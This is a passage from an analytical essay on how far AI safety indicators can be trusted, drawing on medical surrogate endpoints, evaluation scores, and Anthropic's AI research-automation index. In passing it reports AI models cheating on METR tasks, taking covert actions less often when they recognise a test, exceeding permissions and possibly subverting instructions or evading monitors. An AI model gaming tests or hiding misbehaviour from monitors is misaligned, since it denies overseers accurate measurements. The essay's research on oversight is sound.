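In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate of covert actions would be 5%. If it was 13% before training, the developer has made real progress by cutting it to about two-fifths of its former level, but the test results suggest a much larger cut, to one thirty-seventh.

Cheating can also make a score misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

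The way we score cheating can change a model's measured horizon. If a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, succeeds honestly at 40, cheats at 30 and fails at 30, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if we exclude the cheating runs. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon by the first method but within it by the other two. Running more tasks would not tell us which method to use. Such cheating is not surprising, because developers train models partly on tasks that software scores automatically, which rewards a model for anything that raises the score.

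### Evaluation scores as surrogates for user outcomes

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the medical statistics most directly to AI. Suppose a company wants to change the instructions given to an AI customer-support agent. It can compare how the old and new versions score on a set of sample questions. It can also run an *A/B test*, a randomised trial that gives some users the old version and others the new one. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when the scores are good enough for the company to skip the A/B test.

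Companies usually validate a score by checking that it agrees with human judgements of individual answers. Schultzberg argues that this doesn't show whether changes that raise the score also improve outcomes for users. Each change to the product is like one clinical trial, with one effect on the score and one on the outcome. The company therefore needs evidence of trial-level surrogacy, meaning that across many past changes similar to the new one, the effect on the score predicted the effect on the outcome.

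#### Two kinds of surrogacy that can come apart

Schultzberg proves that a score can meet the Prentice criteria for every change the company makes and still have no trial-level surrogacy, and that the reverse is also possible. The first half of the proof uses a hypothetical example with four equally common kinds of change.

| Effect on the score | Effect on the outcome of each extra point of score | Effect on the outcome |
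|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only through the score, so among users with the same score, the version they received makes no difference to their outcome. The Prentice criteria therefore hold in all four cases. But a change that raises the score, whether by one point or two, is as likely to harm users as to help them. A company that had validated the score perfectly on one change would still not know whether the next change would help or harm users.

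In the second half, every change affects the score exactly as much as the outcome, so the score correctly identifies which changes to adopt. However, each user's score and outcome also vary at random, independently of each other. A single user's score is therefore only a rough sign of what the change did, and knowing which version the user received still improves the prediction of the outcome, so Prentice's fourth criterion fails even though the company could safely rely on the score.

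#### How often could scores replace a trial?

Even if a score predicted outcomes fairly well, a company could decide on few changes from scores alone. In Schultzberg's example, the trial-level R² is 0.6, about as high as for diastolic blood pressure and stroke. The company accepts at most a 10% chance that a change it adopts on scores alone doesn't benefit users. Without an A/B test, it could then adopt a change if the measured score rose by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject one if the score fell by at least 3.02 points. Only 14% of changes would meet the first threshold and 6% the second, so the other 80% would still need an A/B test.

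Measurement error can also make a good surrogate look weak. Both the score and the A/B test come from limited samples, so each measured effect is partly noise. In Schultzberg's example, a true R² of 0.6 would look like 0.24 in the company's records. He shows how to correct for noise of a known size. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may be false if a company scores the same conversations it uses to measure outcomes. In one of his simulations, related errors made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.98.

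#### When a judge makes an improvement look like a decline

Companies often use another AI model to judge the answers. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake about both versions, a real improvement looks smaller but still shows up. If the judge is less accurate about one version, it can make the worse version look better.

Suppose the old version gives good answers 63% of the time and the new one 65%. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers and wrongly passes 5% of its bad ones, so the old version's pass rate is

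0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

The new version writes in a slightly different style, and the judge recognises only 87% of its good answers. Its pass rate is

0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2 points now appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Scoring more answers would only make the company more confident of the wrong conclusion. AI judges tend to favour text they generated themselves, which is one known cause of such bias. The company can correct for the bias by having people check a sample of answers from both versions, then working out how accurate the judge is on each version.

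A model's awareness of being tested creates a similar problem for safety training. The training changes both the model and how well the test measures it. Human checks are harder here because the developer would need to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

#### The check against 183 real experiments

Schultzberg also tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After he removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, 183 comparisons remained. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked.

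The relationship was very weak. After correction for noise, the R² was 0.023, so differences in the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The noise was modest, so it probably did not hide a strong relationship. The rule would have adopted a headline without a test only if its rating rose by at least 134 points, but the largest possible rise was 100. It would therefore have sent every headline to an A/B test, which was right because the ratings predicted clicks so poorly.

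This result is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general. The judge rated clarity, and a headline that withholds information may well attract more clicks than a clear one. The experiments also compared headlines, not versions of an AI system. But they do show that researchers can measure an indicator precisely, have a plausible reason to think it matters, and still learn almost nothing about the outcome.

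#### Mixing different kinds of change

Conversely, pooling different kinds of changes can make a score look more predictive than it is. Suppose a company makes small changes to its instructions, which have little effect on either scores or outcomes, and sometimes switches to a much better model, which raises both. Across all the changes, higher scores go with better outcomes, but among the small changes, scores may not predict outcomes at all. Schultzberg gives an example in which the R² is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 when they are combined.

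He considers comparisons between whole AI models the extreme case, because the models differ so much in ability. The evidence from hacking tests has the same limit, because it compares generations of models. Newer models score higher and have broken into more systems, but that doesn't show that a model would break into fewer systems if its developer lowered its score, for example by training it to refuse certain requests.

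### Why outcomes disappear once scores decide

Before a company relies on scores, it runs A/B tests and can compare the scores with the results. Once it adopts high-scoring changes without testing them, it no longer measures their effects and continues to test only changes with middling scores. If high scores then stop predicting good outcomes, the company's data may look the same as before.

Schultzberg simulated this failure. Partway through the simulation, changes with very large score gains begin to help users less, as might happen if the company's engineers learned what the judge scores highly. The company then adopts about 19 of every 150 changes on scores alone. About six of those 19 (31%) don't help users, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

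The remedy is to keep running A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise adopt on scores alone. When the simulated company tested 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of the simulations, usually within a few rounds of changes. The number of bad changes it adopted over the rest of the simulation fell from 59 to 23. These tests can run while the company introduces a change, so they need not delay it.

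Drug regulators leave a similar gap in the evidence when they approve drugs on a surrogate and no one completes the confirmatory trial. AI developers could check their indicators of common, minor harms by giving a random half of a released model's users an extra safeguard and counting the incidents in each group. Models that fail are much harder to check, because a developer that holds back a model over a dangerous score will not find out whether it would have done any harm. The developer could hardly release a random sample of such models to see.

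## What should be asked of an AI indicator whose target event has never occurred?

People who rely on an indicator of an event that has never happened can still ask for evidence that would expose many of the same kinds of mistakes doctors made with extra heartbeats and HDL. The medical failures suggest seven things to ask for.

1. Say whether the indicator should warn of a harm or certify that a safeguard worked. Extra heartbeats gave a fair warning of death. Doctors went wrong when they took the disappearance of the beats as proof that a drug was saving lives.
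2. Write down the chain of causes from the indicator to the target event, and every other known route to the same harm. Torcetrapib raised aldosterone, which had no place in the theory about HDL. No list will include every route, but outsiders can add to a published one.
3. Change the indicator by more than one method, and check whether the nearest observable outcome changes with it. Doctors trust LDL cholesterol because statins, diet and bowel surgery all prevent about as many heart attacks for the same fall in LDL. HDL failed this test.
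4. Measure broad outcomes as well. A trial of bone density alone would probably have missed the extra strokes on odanacatib.
5. Publish unwelcome results. Other doctors could first read about the lorcainide deaths 13 years after the trial.
6. Keep checking a random sample after people start to rely on the indicator. Many drugs that the FDA approved on a surrogate still have no completed confirmatory trial, and Schultzberg's simulated company reliably noticed its failing score only when it kept testing changes at random.
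7. Grade the evidence, set a date to review the grade, and say in advance what result would end trust in the indicator. Defenders of antiarrhythmic drugs and of HDL both found ways to keep their theories after trials had failed to support them.

The hardest requirement to meet is testing the indicator with several methods of changing it. Suppose a company wants to use the rate of covert actions in tests to predict how its agents will behave in real use. It could lower that rate by retraining the model, giving clearer instructions, or telling the agent it is being monitored, and then count how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary work. If all three methods lower the rate in tests but only clearer instructions reduce the real violations, a good test result for the next safeguard is little evidence that it works.

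The FDA's grades for surrogates can be adapted to AI. A *candidate* indicator would need a written causal chain and some supporting data. A *reasonably likely* one would also need to pass the test of several methods, using an outcome close to the target event. A *validated* one would need data on the target event itself, so no indicator of an unprecedented event can get that grade. Each indicator needs separate grades for warning and for certifying, because it may be useful for only one of them.

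### The share of AI research that AI does

Some researchers fear that AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors, which will then speed it up further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as the state in which AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, do not grow. Nobody has shown that this state has begun, but the paper warns that it would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

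Anyone looking for early signs depends heavily on AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence must come from inside companies like Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

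Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, gives the monthly figures from March to August as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. OpenAI makes a similar but looser claim that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

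Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate them. Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. The 97% figure is weak reassurance, because one level separates "collaborates" from "leads". Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the staff ratings are not a firm standard for judging Claude's.

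Even a perfect rating would not measure speed. A research project might take 100 days, 26 of them on work that Claude could lead. If Claude finishes that work instantly and everything else takes as long as before, the project takes 74 days and runs 1.35 times as fast. If the researchers would have spent those 26 days waiting for an experiment anyway, they save no time. The speedup could also be far greater than 1.35 times if Claude helps with the work in the other 74 days without leading any of it.

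### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the loop would sustain itself. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort yields better algorithms, and better algorithms yield more capable AI. In a simple version of their model, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

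Each factor measures, in percentage terms, how strongly one quantity responds to another. The researchers set the return to research at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one Epoch point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive.

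Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" for the true value of that middle factor, so they offer a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, productivity rises by 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

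This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial also overestimated how much AI had helped them. But the gain per point has probably been rising. If the staff's entire gain came from the last nine of the 16 points, the recent gain would already be at the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three times. With that figure, the return to research rises to about 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. In a METR research note (2026), two of these researchers describe the estimates as a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

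The share of work that AI leads does not appear in this condition. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a different model, concludes that the loop need not start at any particular level of capability. The loop can start before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be fast without the loop. So nobody knows whether a reading of 26%, or 60%, is close to the danger point. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and finds that growth becomes explosive within six years. No data yet exist to test this prediction.

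### Has AI research actually sped up?

The nearest observable outcome is the pace of AI progress. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. From August to October, METR examined the company using internal data, unreleased models' test scores and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

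These findings are compatible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the 80% share also held at the ends of METR's range, AI's contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4 times (1.3 and 3, each raised to the power 0.8). The evidence is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below two.

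METR's estimate also depends on which companies' models it includes. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the ratio fell to 1.4. The lower ratio would be more accurate if Anthropic had been behind its competitors in 2025 and part of its later gain came from catching up.

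The automation index seems to have been late as an early warning of this particular speedup. Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, four months after the date from which METR measured the faster pace. A single trend line from October onwards can't show exactly when progress sped up, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. But METR also found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, which isn't counted in the share of work that Claude leads.

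Measures of pace also lag, because a new model's score reflects the research that went into building it, not what the model will contribute to its successors. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, makes this point and adds that Anthropic attributed the rise in its trend at that time to human research.

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which is harder to interpret. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line of code is as good as before and standard economic assumptions hold, researchers' effective output must have more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree. The field studies in which coding activity rose far more than software releases give reason to doubt that each line is as good as before.

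| Link in the chain | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Developer's word | Claude's ratings, compared with staff ratings |
| Research effort grows as a result | Developer's word and one outside judgement | Staff surveys, amount of code, METR's visit |
| More effort yields better algorithms | Roughly measured | Past growth in research effort and efficiency |
| Better algorithms yield more capable models | Measured, with an assumption | Test scores against computing power |
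| Each gain speeds up the next enough to sustain acceleration | Assumed | Progress sped up, but a single jump would fit as well |
| People can no longer keep pace | Assumed | None |

The measured link from algorithms to capability assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more computing power. Forecasts depend most on whether each gain speeds up the next or the speedup was a single jump, and the data so far fit both. If it was a single jump, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old pace. The AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years' worth if each gain speeds up the next.

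### How the index scores on the other demands

Anthropic presents its measurements as a way to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor by itself, so the index is meant as a warning. But events may not follow the chain in the table. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. That loop could accelerate progress even if people still led all the research. AI could also become much better at narrow, easily checked tasks without improving as fast at other tasks, in which case a high share of AI-led work would make the danger look greater than it is.

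Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a company deliberately changes the share of work that AI leads. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of how much productivity researchers gain from more capable models. A company could extend that idea by giving some teams a newer model, and letting other teams keep their current model but give it more freedom to act without approval. Both changes should raise the share. If only the newer model speeds up research, the share is a poor guide to research speed.

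The broad outcomes to measure include safety research and human oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions, because automation might advance capabilities faster than safety. Anthropic has reported that safety work received about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July, and that monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' actions in August. That low rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that monitors rarely catch them. To tell which, Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research and checking whether the monitors detect it.

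Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures that could alarm people. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Evaluators with that access could rate a random sample of tasks every month without seeing Claude's ratings. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

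The last demand is the furthest from being met. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not proposed thresholds at which its measurements would trigger limits. It is also unclear what result would lead the company to stop trusting the index. One sensible rule would be to stop using the index as a warning if the share rises by another 20 points while outside estimates of the pace stay flat, or if the pace doubles again while the share barely moves. A review every six months would be frequent enough to keep up with new models.

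On this evidence, the index is a candidate indicator for warning. It rose at one company in a year when progress also sped up, and nobody has changed it experimentally. The evidence doesn't support any grade for using the index to certify that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

### Are these demands too slow?

AI models change so quickly that an indicator might be obsolete before a trial like the one in the biology laboratory could finish testing it.

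Most of the demands take little time, although this objection is fair for trials. A company can take a few days to state an indicator's purpose, write down the chain and name the result that would make it stop trusting the indicator. METR's visit to Anthropic took about three months, and random audits can run while people use the indicator. The grade should drop when a new model works very differently from those that researchers tested.

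Under these demands, anyone can still act on a warning right away. A company has to wait only before using a good reading as a reason to relax. If models change too fast for anyone to check whether an indicator still works, that is a reason to rely on it less.

### Is a weak indicator better than none?

For a warning, it often is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a dangerous acceleration is under way. An indicator gives a high reading in half of the cases where it is, and in a fifth of the cases where it isn't. After a high reading, the chance is

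(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 22%

After a low reading, it is

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.8) = 6.5%

A company that would slow down if the risk exceeded 15% should slow down after the high reading. The decision doesn't require accurate numbers, because even if the indicator caught only 40% of dangerous cases, the risk after a high reading would still be 18%.

But if the company will remove a safeguard only when the risk is below 1%, the low reading is far from sufficient. With the same rate of false alarms, the indicator would have to catch about 93% of dangerous cases, and no one can demonstrate that for an event that has never happened. The same weak indicator can therefore justify caution but not removing a safeguard. It becomes worse than having no indicator when people stop looking because of a low reading, as doctors believed their patients were safer because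 drugs had suppressed their irregular heartbeats.

Precautions can also do harm, so a weak warning first supports those that are reversible and impose little burden, such as closer monitoring or a slower release. The AI Futures Project goes much further, calling it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. It describes its analysis as highly preliminary, and the analysis depends on one evaluator's judgement of one company. Under the earlier calculation for a pause, weak evidence alone is not a reason to reject the proposal.

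A reassurance such as Anthropic's needs stricter scrutiny. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier one, partly because staff surveys are hard to calibrate and partly because the argument overlooked acceleration before full automation. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of the loop depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. That quantity could pass the threshold while progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, so the absence of a twofold speedup doesn't show that the loop is weak. To support its reassurance, Anthropic would need to measure the quantity directly in several successive models, show that it stays well below the threshold under less favourable assumptions, and let outsiders see the data.
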